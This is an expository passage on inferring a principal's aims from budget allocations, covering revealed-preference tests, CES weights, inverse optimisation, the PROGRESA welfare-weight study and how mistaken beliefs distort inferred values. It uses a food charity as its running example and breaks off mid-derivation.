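If a principal's choices pass a test with enough power, the assistant can reasonably treat them as coming from some stable set of aims, but it still doesn't know which aims. Suppose a charity ran two courses and six clubs one year, then six courses and two clubs the next, and in each year the other year's bundle would have been £4,000 over budget. If an extra £1,000 was worth one unit of score in both years, Afriat's inequalities require only that the two bundles' scores differ by no more than 4. The charity might much prefer either bundle or not mind which it had.

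Passing the test also doesn't show that anyone weighed up the options. A charity that spent £5 of every £8 on food out of habit would pass however unit costs changed, because there is a utility function for which fixed shares are always best. Choi and colleagues similarly point out that when people handle a complicated problem by following a simple rule, their choices may be perfectly consistent, but the preferences those choices appear to reveal may not be their real ones.

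Consistent choices can still be bad. In the Dutch experiment, someone who put every point in the blue account would have had a perfect consistency score. But both accounts were equally likely to count, so whenever the red account offered more points than the blue, choosing red would have given this person more points at the same odds. To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the accounts had swapped places. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

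Andrews describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets in four areas, including food and risk. Its average consistency index was above 0.997 in each area, higher than people had scored in comparable experiments. But a model this consistent could still divide a user's money according to priorities the user doesn't share.

Passing the test is not enough even for forecasting, because a utility function can fit past purchases well and predict future ones badly, as *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) points out. The paper cites a result by Beigman and Vohra that no finite number of purchases guarantees accurate forecasts if the observer assumes only that more is better and that returns diminish. An assistant therefore has to assume something more specific about the form of the charity's aims to forecast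 next year's split, or to estimate how much the charity values parcels relative to advice cases.

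## Turning an allocation into weights

At its present split, the food charity would give up four parcels for one more debt advice case. That rate is enough to advise on a small donation, but not on a large change, such as a sharp fall in the cost of advice. For that, an assistant needs a model of the charity's aims with *weights*, numbers that set how much one result counts against another. The assistant can calculate weights from the accounts only after assuming a mathematical form for the model, and different forms give very different weights.

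### How the assumed form changes the weights

Economists often assume a *constant elasticity of substitution*. If the charity provides *x*₁ parcels and *x*₂ advice cases, this form gives the result a score of

*U* = (*a*₁*x*₁^ρ + *a*₂*x*₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *a*₁ is the weight on food and *a*₂ the weight on advice. The number ρ, which can't exceed 1, represents substitutability, or how readily more of one result makes up for less of the other. At ρ = 1, a parcel is always worth the same fraction of a case. As ρ falls, the two services become worse substitutes, until in the limit the charity wants them only in a fixed proportion. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, so economists use its limit there, under which each service's share of the charity's budget stays constant.

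To find the weights, start with the value of one more parcel, which is *a*₁*x*₁^(ρ−1) × *U*^(1−ρ). The value of one more case is the same expression with *a*₂ and *x*₂. By the equal-value condition, each of these values divided by its unit cost must give the same number at the best split. The factor *U*^(1−ρ) cancels, which leaves

*a*₁ / *a*₂ = (*c*₁ / *c*₂) × (*x*₁ / *x*₂)^(1−ρ)

The weight ratio is the quantity ratio raised to the power 1 − ρ, times the unit-cost ratio. Balcan and colleagues derive the same condition for a shopper's best bundle.

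Suppose the food grant did not affect the charity's split. A parcel costs a quarter as much as a case, and the charity provides 20,000 parcels and 3,000 cases, or 6.67 parcels per case. The table gives the weights for three values of ρ. The last column gives the number of cases the charity would choose if it still had £800,000 but a case cost £50 instead of £100.

| ρ | Food weight divided by advice weight | Parcels it would give up for one more case | Cases chosen at £50 each |
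|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 4 | about 8,700 |
| 0 | 1.67 | 4 | 6,000 |
| −1 | 11.1 | 4 | about 4,800 |

An assistant that assumed ρ = 0.5 would report that advice has more weight than food, while one that assumed ρ = −1 would report that food has eleven times the weight of advice. Both would fit the accounts perfectly. When the services are poor substitutes for each other, the value of another parcel drops steeply as the number of parcels grows, so food must have a very large weight for the last of 20,000 parcels to still be worth a quarter of a case.

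An allocation free of constraints therefore determines only the marginal trade-off, and the weights also depend on the assumed functional form. In the middle row, the weight ratio of 1.67 equals the charity's spending ratio, £5 on food for every £3 on advice. Someone who treats budget shares as weights is assuming ρ = 0, probably without realising it.

The assumption matters little for how the charity should spend another £10,000, but a lot for how it should respond if the cost of a case halves. How the charity actually responded to such a change would be evidence about ρ, provided its aims stayed the same. With three or more services, the assistant would also assume that every pair is equally substitutable, though breakfast clubs may replace parcels much better than debt advice does.

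### Why the weights depend on the units

Suppose each parcel contains ten meals, and the assistant counts meals instead of parcels. The charity's allocation is unchanged, but the assistant now records it as 200,000 meals at £2.50 each. This change of unit raises the ratio of the food weight to the advice weight from 11.1 to 111 at ρ = −1, and lowers it from 0.65 to 0.20 at ρ = 0.5. The ratio stays the same only at ρ = 0. It doesn't fall to a tenth in any of these cases, though one might expect it to because a meal is a tenth of a parcel.

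In *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions*, Embrey (2019) describes a goldsmith who spends equal amounts on gold and skilled labour. At ρ = 0.5, the weight on gold is 1/11 if the goldsmith measures it in grams and 100/101 if he measures it in tonnes. Embrey recommends dividing each quantity by a reference amount before calculating the weights. If the charity used last year's quantities as the reference, the weights would be 5/8 for food and 3/8 for advice for any value of ρ.

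This makes the weights comparable, but only by turning them back into budget shares. The director would learn nothing about priorities from them that wasn't already in the accounts, and the assistant would still need ρ to predict the effect of a cost change. Even well-chosen units don't measure what a parcel or a case does for the person who receives it.

### Inverse optimisation

The calculation for the charity is a simple case of *inverse optimisation*, finding the aims under which an observed decision would have been the best one. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) surveys the methods. An analyst begins with the *forward problem* of finding the best decision given the aims and the constraints. For the charity, this means choosing the numbers of parcels and cases that give the highest score for £800,000. The inverse problem is to work out the weights from the known decision.

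One can test a set of weights with *optimality conditions*, a few equations that hold only at the best decision. This avoids comparing the charity's decision with every other plan it could have afforded, of which there are far too many. The equal-value condition is one example. In a linear problem, where every extra unit adds the same value and uses the same resources as the one before, the conditions involve *shadow prices*. The shadow price of a limit is the value of loosening it by one unit, so it is zero for a limit with room to spare. At the best decision, the value of a unit of each result equals the value of the resources it uses, measured at the shadow prices. Chan and colleagues explain that Ahuja and Orlin used these conditions in 2001 to turn the inverse of a linear problem into another linear problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

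Many sets of weights often satisfy the conditions. Analysts then commonly choose the set closest to a prior estimate, which might come from an expert or a language model.

With real records, there is also often no set of weights that fits every decision. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons: the true aims may not have the assumed form, the records may contain errors, and people may settle for less than the best. The analyst then looks for the weights with the smallest *loss*, a measure of how badly they fit the decisions.

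The *predictability loss* is the squared distance between the principal's actual decision and the nearest decision the weights predict. The *suboptimality loss* is how far the actual decision's score falls below the best available score under those weights. The two can differ a lot. Suppose the charity's aims have ρ = 0, and it mistakenly moves £100,000 from advice to food. It has misplaced an eighth of its budget, but by its own aims the result is only as bad as losing about £30,000 and dividing the rest correctly. A third measure, the *first-order loss*, estimates how much the principal could have gained by moving resources if the value of the last unit had stayed constant.

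The predictability loss is the natural choice for forecasting because, with enough data, it leads to the best predictions the assumed form allows. But it is very hard to minimise in large problems. The suboptimality loss is much easier to work with, though Chan and colleagues note that it lacks the same statistical guarantee.

A small loss doesn't mean the weights are right. As Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out, two different scoring rules always lead to the same decisions if they rank the options in the same order. At best, an observer can learn which decision the principal would make in each situation.

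### Why one decision can fit many aims

The charity's accounts gave an exact trade-off because the charity could have moved a pound in either direction. Now suppose that it has only enough advisers for 3,000 cases, and that each case and each parcel has a constant value. The charity handles all 3,000 cases and spends the other £500,000 on parcels. Its decision is at a *corner*, where two limits meet, here the budget and the number of advisers. This decision is the best one whether a case is worth four parcels or four hundred, so the accounts show only that a case is worth at least four.

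If we plot the weight on food against the weight on advice, the aims that fit this decision form a wedge with its point at zero. With more than two results, the wedge becomes a cone. In *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) show that if the aims in a linear problem come from a continuous distribution and the limits keep every quantity bounded, the best decision is a single corner with probability one. Any other outcome would require an exact tie, such as a case being worth exactly four parcels.

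Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that seeing the same decision again doesn't shrink the cone, because the cone depends only on the corner. If the charity repeated its plan for ten years at the same costs and with the same number of advisers, the last nine sets of accounts would rule out nothing new.

Ahmadi and colleagues ran simulations to see what more data improves, generating between 10 and 10,000 noisy records of a single decision in each one. For decisions with ten quantities, going from 10 records to 10,000 cut the median error in the estimated decision from 1.5 to 0.06. More records didn't improve the estimated aims. They compared these with the true aims using the cosine between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The median was between 0.07 and 0.23 in every setting. A method that minimises the suboptimality loss scored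 between 0.28 and 0.74, but it couldn't identify the true aims either, because every set of aims in the cone fits equally well.

Even the improvement in the estimated decision may not carry over to real budgets. The simulated errors could push a recorded decision past the limits as easily as inside them. A charity can't handle more cases than its advisers have time for, so its errors all fall inside the limits, and averaging them would move the estimate away from the corner.

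Decisions made under different conditions can shrink the cone. If the cost of a case rose to £150 and the charity still handled 3,000 cases, a case would have to be worth at least six parcels. If the cost then rose to £200 and the charity cut its advice service, a case would have to be worth no more than eight. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) explains that the remaining aims are those that fit every decision, so each new condition can narrow the range but never widen it, as long as the aims stay the same.

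Some methods choose one set of weights from the cone anyway. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) uses the *incenter*, the direction furthest from the cone's boundary, partly because it is easy to compute. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) uses the *circumcenter*, the direction that minimises the largest possible angle between the chosen weights and the true ones. For the charity with 3,000 cases at £100 each, both rules would value a case at about 8.1 parcels. This is a reasonable convention when a program requires a single number, but nothing the charity did favours 8.1 over 5 or 50. If an assistant told the director "you value a case at eight parcels", that figure would come from the assistant's choice of rule.

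It is safer to check whether the answer to the director's question is the same for every aim in the cone. If a case became cheaper, the charity should keep all its advisers busy whichever aims were true. If a case rose to £150, the answer would depend on which aims were true, so the assistant should ask. *Deciding When to Decide* tests this approach on a problem with six options and three weights, in which the chosen option was the best under 40.6% of all possible weightings. When its cost rose by 25%, it remained the best option under some of those weightings but not others. When its cost rose by 95%, switching was better under all of them, so the decision did not depend on knowing the exact weights.

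### Risk preferences from investment portfolios

Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, used these methods to estimate how much risk investors would accept. They assumed that an investor divides money among assets to make the following as small as possible:

½ × (variance of the portfolio's return) − *r* × (its expected return)

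The unknown *r* is the investor's risk tolerance. A higher *r* means the investor will accept more risk for a given gain in expected return. Yu and colleagues estimated the variances and expected returns from past prices, so they only had to infer *r*. They recovered it almost exactly from portfolios they had generated with this same formula, as they should have, since those portfolios fit the assumed form by construction.

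In a harder test, a trading program rebalanced nine portfolios daily from April 2019 to December 2020, using a more complicated rule that looked several periods ahead. Each portfolio provided 425 daily allocations. The portfolios had 10, 50 or 100 assets and a target return of 10%, 20% or 30% a year. Among portfolios of the same size, those with higher targets generally had a higher estimated *r*, though some estimates swung sharply when markets fell in March 2020. This is good evidence that the method can rank investors by risk tolerance even when the assumed form is somewhat wrong.

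The estimates are less reliable as absolute numbers. Larger portfolios usually had a lower estimated *r*, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to a numerical effect of spreading the same total over more assets. Like the charity's weights, *r* depends partly on how the analyst describes the allocation.

Yu and colleagues then studied seven mutual funds, using 24 quarterly reports of their holdings from March 2015 to December 2020. To compare funds of different sizes, they grouped the assets into sectors or statistical factors. Funds with a higher average *r* broadly tended to have a higher *beta*, a standard measure of how strongly a fund moves with the market. With the assets grouped by sector, the two funds that track the S&P 500 had an *r* between 0.2 and 0.5, and some actively managed funds had higher values.

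The match suggests that *r* measures how risky a fund's holdings are, but not necessarily what anyone prefers. The manager of an S&P 500 fund buys what is in the index and doesn't choose the level of risk. The method also treats past returns as the investor's expectations, so a cautious investor who expected technology shares to do unusually well might hold a lot of them and appear bold.

### How many observations it takes

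Beigman and Vohra's result means that an observer must assume some form for the buyer's values to be sure of forecasting purchases accurately, even with error-free records. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, showed that forecasting becomes possible if each unit of a good has a constant value up to some maximum quantity.

The method narrows each trade-off in the same way that the charity's was narrowed to between six and eight parcels. For every pair of goods, it keeps a lower and an upper limit on how much one is worth relative to the other. If the buyer takes a larger fraction of the available supply of one good than of another, the first must offer at least as much value per pound spent, so the ratio of their prices gives a new limit. The number of purchases required grows roughly with the square of the number of goods.

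Balcan and colleagues reduced this to a number proportional to *d*/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of goods and ε is the acceptable probability of a wrong prediction. They also proved that no method can do much better. For ten spending categories and a 5% error rate, *d*/ε is 200, or almost 17 years of monthly budgets. The requirement could be several times higher or lower, because the formula leaves out a constant. A number proportional to *d*/ε is also enough for aims with constant elasticity of substitution, but only if the observer already knows ρ.

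These results assume that the prices and budget for each observation, past or future, are drawn at random from the same distribution, independently of the other observations. They also assume that the buyer always chooses the best bundle and never faces a tie. Balcan and colleagues relax the assumption about the buyer. If the buyer's purchases fail to fit the assumed form a fraction η of the time, the error rate can be kept to about η + ε.

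An assistant rarely has data like this. A charity sets one budget a year and often starts from the previous one, so its decisions are not independent. Its unit costs tend to rise together, and its aims may change long before it has set 200 budgets. A household makes many more purchases, but often at nearly the same prices. Maya the nurse might buy 480 takeaways at £15 each over two years. If her income and other prices also stayed the same, an assistant would learn little more about her aims from all of those purchases than from one month's.

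The guarantee also covers predictions, not weights. Zadimoghaddam and Roth point out that the limits on relative values only have to be tight enough to predict what the buyer will choose. If a case never costs more than £100, an assistant could predict all of the charity's budgets without learning whether a case is worth five parcels or fifty.

An observer who can set the prices learns much faster. In Balcan and colleagues' analysis, such an observer can learn aims with constant elasticity of substitution from a fixed number of questions, however many goods there are. An assistant can't set the charity's costs, but it can ask the director how many cases the charity would handle if each one cost £50. An answer near 8,700 would suggest a ρ of about 0.5, and one near 4,800 a ρ of about −1.

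## Separating what the principal values from what the money achieves

The food charity might be willing to give up four parcels for one more debt advice case because it cares more about people in debt than about people short of food, or because a case helps a person more than a parcel does. The accounts fit both explanations. To choose between them, an assistant needs evidence about what parcels and cases achieve.

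### Serving one district first

Suppose the charity can afford to start a delivery service in only one of two districts, and it picks district A. Every £100 of deliveries prevents 30 missed meals in A, which has no cheap food shop, and 10 in district B.

A *welfare weight* is how much a given benefit to one group counts against the same benefit to another. Let *w*(A) and *w*(B) be the weights on preventing one missed meal in each district. Starting in A fits the charity's aims if

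30 × *w*(A) > 10 × *w*(B), or *w*(A) > *w*(B) / 3

So the choice shows only that A's weight is more than a third of B's. The charity might count a meal in B as worth two in A and still begin with A. Someone who saw the order but not the effects would probably conclude that the charity favoured A.

An observer would have learned much more if the charity had known these figures and still begun in B, because B's weight would then have to be more than three times A's. An allocation is most informative about whom the principal favours when the money would have done more good elsewhere.

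### The values implied by a Mexican poverty score

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, extended this reasoning to thousands of households and several kinds of benefit. They studied PROGRESA, a Mexican government programme that began giving cash to poor families in 1997. Transfers averaged 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. Within poor communities, the programme ranked households by a poverty score based on income, housing, occupation, language and other characteristics.

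The model gives each household a score for how much a transfer to it is worth:

value of the transfer = *w* × (*b*₁*g*₁ + *b*₂*g*₂ + *b*₃*g*₃ + *a*)

Here *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ are the changes that the transfer brings to the household's consumption, its young children's sick days and its older children's missed school days. The *b*s are the weights on those outcomes, and *a* is the value of giving the transfer whatever it achieves. The welfare weight *w* depends on the household's income, its size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and education of its head. If the ranking follows these values, apart from random errors, an analyst can work backwards from it in two steps:

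1. Predict how much each household would gain. When the programme began, its administrators randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998, and the other 186 had to wait until 2000. By comparing the two groups, Björkegren and colleagues estimated the average effects and how they varied with a household's characteristics. On average, the transfers raised consumption by about 16% and cut sick days by 0.165 per child, but hardly changed school attendance. Indigenous households gained more consumption than others.
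2. Find the weights that make the actual ranking most likely, given those gains. Björkegren and colleagues did this for 7,767 households with both a young child and a school-age child. They treated the ranking as a series of choices, in which the programme picks the top household from the whole list, then the next from those that remain, and so on. Nearly all these households qualified for about the same sum, so differences in cost don't confuse the comparison.

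The table gives the main results on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no difference and a positive number means a higher priority or weight. The last two columns come from a revised score the government introduced in 2003 and from a survey of Mexican residents twenty years later.

| | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Welfare weight, 1999 score | Welfare weight, 2003 score | Welfare weight, residents in 2023 |
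|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each extra member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

The implied welfare weight for indigenous households was lower, at −0.174 (95% interval −0.225 to −0.042), even though their ranking far above otherwise similar households looks like favouritism. On this estimate, a given benefit to an indigenous household counted about 84% as much as the same benefit to another household.

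An indigenous household can rank higher despite its lower weight if it gains more from a transfer. Björkegren and colleagues estimated a weight of 6.07 on the logarithm of consumption, with *a* set to 1. As a rough example that leaves aside health and schooling, suppose a transfer raises log consumption by 0.1 in a non-indigenous household and by 0.2 in an indigenous one. The transfer is then worth 1 + 0.607, or about 1.61, in the non-indigenous household and 0.84 × (1 + 1.214), or about 1.86, in the indigenous one.

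Björkegren and colleagues also calculated the ranking that would have followed if every household had the same welfare weight and the outcome weights stayed as estimated. Indigenous households would have had a priority of 1.987 instead of 0.606. The other characteristics in the table kept their signs after the adjustment for gains, so the 1999 score appears to favour poorer, larger and less educated households beyond what they stood to gain.

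The weights on outcomes are harder to interpret, because families decide how to spend the cash. If the programme's designers had trusted parents' choices, the model would put no separate weight on consumption. The large positive weight suggests that the designers valued consumption more than parents did. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the researchers' own summary, suggests that designers may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children. The weights on health and schooling are too imprecise to conclude much from.

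### Why the method needs an exclusion restriction

The estimates rely on an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some characteristic affects how much a household gains but not how much the policymaker cares about the household. Björkegren and colleagues used fine details of who lived in each household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. These details helped predict the gains but probably gave officials no reason to favour a family.

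Two households may differ in these details even though officials care about them equally. If the household that would gain more usually ranks higher, the ranking responds to gains, and the size of the response helps an analyst estimate the weights on outcomes. The analyst can then check whether indigenous households rank higher or lower than their gains alone would put them.

Without the restriction, the analyst can explain any ranking by welfare weights alone. The analyst can set every *b* to zero and say that officials care more about whoever ranks higher. This would fit the PROGRESA ranking as well as Björkegren and colleagues' explanation does, and no amount of data on the same characteristics would rule it out.

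The food charity's choice between districts has this problem because an assistant that knows only where people live can't tell whether the charity picked A because it cares more about A's residents or because deliveries achieve more there. Knowing whom the charity serves first within each district would help. Suppose deliveries do more for people without a car, and the charity doesn't care about car ownership for its own sake. If the charity serves people without cars first, it is probably responding to what deliveries achieve.

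But the charity might put them first because they tend to be poorer. The assistant would then wrongly conclude that the charity was concerned with results, when its concern was for poor people. Björkegren and colleagues warn of the same error in their own method. If officials favour needy families, and those families also tend to have large gains in food consumption, an analyst who leaves need out of the welfare weights may conclude that officials value everyone equally and care a lot about food.

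An analyst who can't defend any exclusion can assume part of the answer and estimate the rest, for example by assuming that only health matters and finding the welfare weights that would then fit. With assumptions like this, Björkegren and colleagues found a positive weight on indigenous households, though usually smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. They attribute the change of sign to these versions putting much less value on consumption, where indigenous households gained most.

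### How firm the PROGRESA result is

The sign of the indigenous weight also depends on how gains in consumption are measured. The main version uses logarithms, so a rise from 100 to 110 pesos counts as much as a rise from 200 to 220. When Björkegren and colleagues counted every peso equally, the indigenous weight became positive but remained much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking would suggest. It was also positive when they used only eligibility, not the order of the ranking, although the interval nearly reached zero.

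*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), an earlier version of the study, estimated the gains with machine learning and put the welfare weight of indigenous households 11.7% below that of other households. Its abstract stated that indigenous households had a lower welfare weight. The 2025 abstract states only that their weight was not higher, and even that depends on the logarithm. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that larger gains explain most of indigenous households' higher rank. It is uncertain whether the remainder is slight favour or slight disfavour.

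This uncertainty affects the comparison with the later columns of the table. The government revised the score in 2003 to raise the priority of older and smaller households. The indigenous weight under the new score was slightly positive (interval 0.005 to 0.196), and the 429 residents surveyed in 2023 also gave indigenous households a slightly higher weight. On these estimates, only the 2003 score matches what residents want, although the 1999 weight changes sign under a reasonable alternative measure and the survey came 24 years after the 1999 score.

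The survey gives clearer evidence of a disagreement about outcomes. Residents put far more weight on preventing children's sick days than either score did. Their weight was −0.740 per sick day, compared with −0.05 in the 1999 score. (The weights are negative because sickness is bad.) The residents' figure depends on rescaling, because the survey couldn't measure weights in the same units as the ranking, but the gap is large.

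### When the principal is wrong about what works

Björkegren and colleagues used the effects the trial measured, but the officials who designed the score had to rely on the effects they expected. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that if those expectations were wrong, the weights don't describe the officials' values.

The same mistake can reverse a conclusion about the food charity. Suppose the charity delivers to district B first because its director believes that £100 prevents four times as many missed meals there as in A, when in fact it prevents three times as many in A as in B. An assistant that uses the true effects will infer that the charity values B's residents more than three times as much as A's. Given the director's belief, the choice shows only that the charity values B's residents more than a quarter as much as A's, so the director might well care more about A.

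Donors may make errors like this on a much larger scale. The Happier Lives Institute (2025) estimates that the best charities do about 1,000 times as much good per pound as a typical charity in a rich country, and that people underestimate the difference by a factor of more than 300, which would mean they think the best charities are only about three times as good. Suppose an assistant sees from a bank statement that a user gives £20 a month to a typical British charity. If it assumes that the user knows the institute's figure, it will infer that the user values benefits to the people this charity helps at least 1,000 times as much as the same benefits to others. But if the user believes the best charities are only three times as good, valuing those benefits about three times as much is enough to explain the donation. The institute recommends charities, so it has an interest in a large figure,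 but even if the true ratio were 50, the assistant would badly misjudge what this user values by assuming they knew it.

Officials have mistaken expectations too. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports that policymakers in experiments expected better results from development programmes than researchers did, and were more confident in their predictions, despite knowing the programmes less well. This optimism distorts the relative weights inferred from officials' choices only if they overrate some programmes by a larger proportion than others. That could easily happen, because participants also revised their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad.

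An AI system can make this mistake because it knows more than the person it is learning from. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine someone who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left will bring the robot back on the right, near the treasure, so they prefer it to move left. An AI that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes the person knows this too, will conclude that they want something on the left.

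Marklund and Van Roy solve this by modeling a choice between two routes as depending on what happens along each route and on the person's own estimate of what its end point will lead to. When both routes end in the same place, that estimate cancels out, and the choice reflects only what the person wants. They prove that, under two assumptions about how the person's choices relate to their long-term preferences, this recovers the person's goals even if their beliefs are wrong.

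An assistant could adapt the idea by asking the director to choose between results instead of projects. The answer to "Would you rather prevent 30 missed meals in A or 30 in B?" doesn't depend on what anyone thinks deliveries achieve. Without such a question, a handful of decisions will rarely be enough to separate the director's values from their beliefs about deliveries. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a method for inferring preferences and false beliefs together, and notes that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

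Beliefs also change as people learn. A charity that has just started giving debt advice may spend its first few years finding out what the advice achieves, so its early budgets will partly reflect guesses. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. They proved that if the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can learn which option is best for the learner, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is. Recovering that requires a stronger assumption about how the learner chooses, such as that the odds of picking an option rise in a known way with its estimated value. An assistant should therefore give more weight to the charity's recent budgets than to its early ones,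 and should be wary of putting a number on the strength of a preference.

### Why implied values can scatter

When an analyst infers a value from each of many decisions, those values may vary too widely to be anyone's actual values. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), for example, compiles cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

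If these medians were what the country was willing to pay, Americans would value a year of life almost 150 times as much when a toxin threatened it as when medicine could save it. Tengs and her colleague John Graham instead took the pattern as a sign of waste. In a later study, they calculated that spending the same money differently could save about 60,000 more lives a year.

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, gives several other explanations. Heinzerling, a law professor, had opposed Graham's appointment to a senior White House post, but much of her case rests on details anyone can check. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls that no regulator put into effect. The most expensive, at $99 billion per year of life, would have controlled chloroform from paper mills, and no agency had proposed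 it. Whether a measure was adopted matters for inferring values, because adoption is evidence that someone thought a year of life worth at least what the measure would spend to save it, while rejection is evidence that they thought it worth less.

The estimates were also unreliable. Two analyses of a ban on one kind of foam insulation put its cost at $11,000 and $220,000 per year of life saved. Two estimates for controlling arsenic at glass plants were $2.3 million and $51 million. For either decision, an analyst's inference about how much the government valued life would differ roughly twentyfold depending on which estimate they used.

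Heinzerling points out that toxin controls also prevent nonfatal illnesses and protect ecosystems, yet the calculation attributes their whole cost to the lives saved. Tengs and Graham also discounted future benefits by 5% a year, which reduces a year of life 42 years from now to about an eighth of a year. Cancer tends to develop late in life and long after exposure, so discounting makes toxin control look especially expensive. Whether to discount future lives is a moral question, so part of the scatter may come from the analysts' values instead of the government's.

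Some of the scatter may still reflect mistakes or real differences in what agencies cared about. But an extreme implied value is usually a reason to check the analysis before attributing that value to anyone. Lockwood and Weinzierl drew a similar lesson in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, which examines the values implied by American taxes between 1979 and 2010. They argue that the results either cast doubt on such inferences as a guide to what policy should aim for or challenge assumptions economists routinely make about welfare.

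A principal who lacks information can also appear to hold extreme values. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compares giving help to the people at highest risk with giving it to those who would gain most from it. Where targeting by gain worked at all, only fairly extreme welfare weights could justify targeting by risk. According to the study, however, limited data often makes gains hard to predict. An agency that targets by risk may therefore have ordinary values but no reliable way to tell who would gain.

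### Working without a trial

Few principals have a trial like PROGRESA's. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that analysts without one might estimate effects from non-experimental data or borrow estimates from studies of similar programmes. For a small charity, borrowed estimates are probably the best available, and they will be rough. The assistant should therefore state a range for the effects and calculate the range of weights consistent with it.

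Suppose studies of other advice services suggest that one more debt advice case does between two and ten times as much good as one more food parcel. If the food grant makes no difference to the charity's split, one more case is worth four parcels to it. The welfare weight on advice clients, relative to people who receive food, is then 4 divided by the ratio of the effects:

| Good done by a case, relative to a parcel | Implied weight on advice clients, relative to food recipients |
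|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 |
| 4 times | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.4 |

The assistant can report that the weight lies between 0.4 and 2, and that the budget therefore doesn't show which group the charity favours. A narrower range for how much good a case does compared with a parcel might settle the question. If a case did between five and ten times as much good, the weight would lie between 0.4 and 0.8, and the charity would be counting advice clients for less than parcel recipients, provided it believed those figures.

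The assistant can ask the director how much more good they think a case does than a parcel. If the answer is four times, the split is consistent with caring about both groups equally. If the best evidence is that a case does eight times as much good, the assistant should show the director that evidence, and shouldn't report that the charity cares less about people in debt. If the director accepts the evidence and does care equally about both groups, an unrestricted donation of £10,000 would do twice as much good spent on 100 cases as on 400 parcels.

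## Establishing which options the principal had

The estimate that the food charity would give up four parcels for one more advice case was based on the assumption that its food grant made no difference. To check that assumption, an assistant has to establish the charity's *choice set*, the options it knew about and could have chosen.

### Limits to look for

Several kinds of limit can take options away:

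- A legal duty can fix an amount. If a court orders a father to pay £300 a month in child maintenance, the payment is no guide to what he would have given freely.
- Contracts and debts carry old decisions forward. A tenant halfway through a twelve-month lease may be unable to move to a cheaper flat, even if she regrets signing.
- Grant conditions tie money to one use, like the charity's £400,000 for food.
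- Some things come only in a minimum size. A parent who needs two hours of childcare may have to buy a whole day because the nursery sells nothing shorter.
- The principal may never have noticed an option. A pensioner who hasn't heard of a discounted broadband tariff did not turn it down. (Someone who knows about the tariff but never gets round to switching did have the option, and habit is the likelier explanation.)

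Limits like these can cover most of a budget. In the US federal budget, Congress sets *discretionary* spending in annual appropriation acts, while eligibility rules and payment formulas in other laws generally determine *mandatory* spending. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Spending Proposals in the President's 2027 Budget* (2026) puts mandatory spending at $4.5 trillion in 2026 and discretionary spending at $1.9 trillion. Interest adds about $1.0 trillion, according to the office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). About three quarters of federal spending is therefore set outside annual appropriations.

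Social Security, the state pension and disability programme, will cost $1,666 billion this year, against $885 billion of discretionary spending on defence. Most of the Social Security spending follows from laws that earlier Congresses passed, so the larger figure doesn't show that the present Congress puts pensions ahead of defence. But Congress can change those laws, so they constrain it much less over ten years than over one. The labels "mandatory" and "discretionary" are also an imperfect guide to which spending Congress was free to choose. In June 2026, as CBO notes, lawmakers gave two border and immigration agencies $70 billion of mandatory funding for work that Congress usually funds through annual appropriations.

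### When the charity's grant matters

Half of the charity's £800,000 comes from the food grant, and the other half has no conditions. The grant condition is *binding* if the charity would spend less on food without it, and *slack* if the charity would spend the same amount.

Suppose that the charity's aims have a logarithmic form, in which doubling the spending on a service always adds the same value. This is the ρ = 0 case from earlier, where weights equal budget shares. If *F* is spending on food, *A* is spending on advice, and *a* and *b* are their weights, the charity wants the highest value of

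*a* ln *F* + *b* ln *A*, with *F* + *A* = £800,000 and *F* ≥ £400,000

The last pound spent on food is worth *a*/*F*, and the last pound spent on advice is worth *b*/*A*. Let λ be the shadow price of the condition, meaning what the charity would gain if it could move one pound from the grant to advice. At the best split,

*b*/*A* − *a*/*F* = λ, with λ ≥ 0 and λ × (*F* − £400,000) = 0

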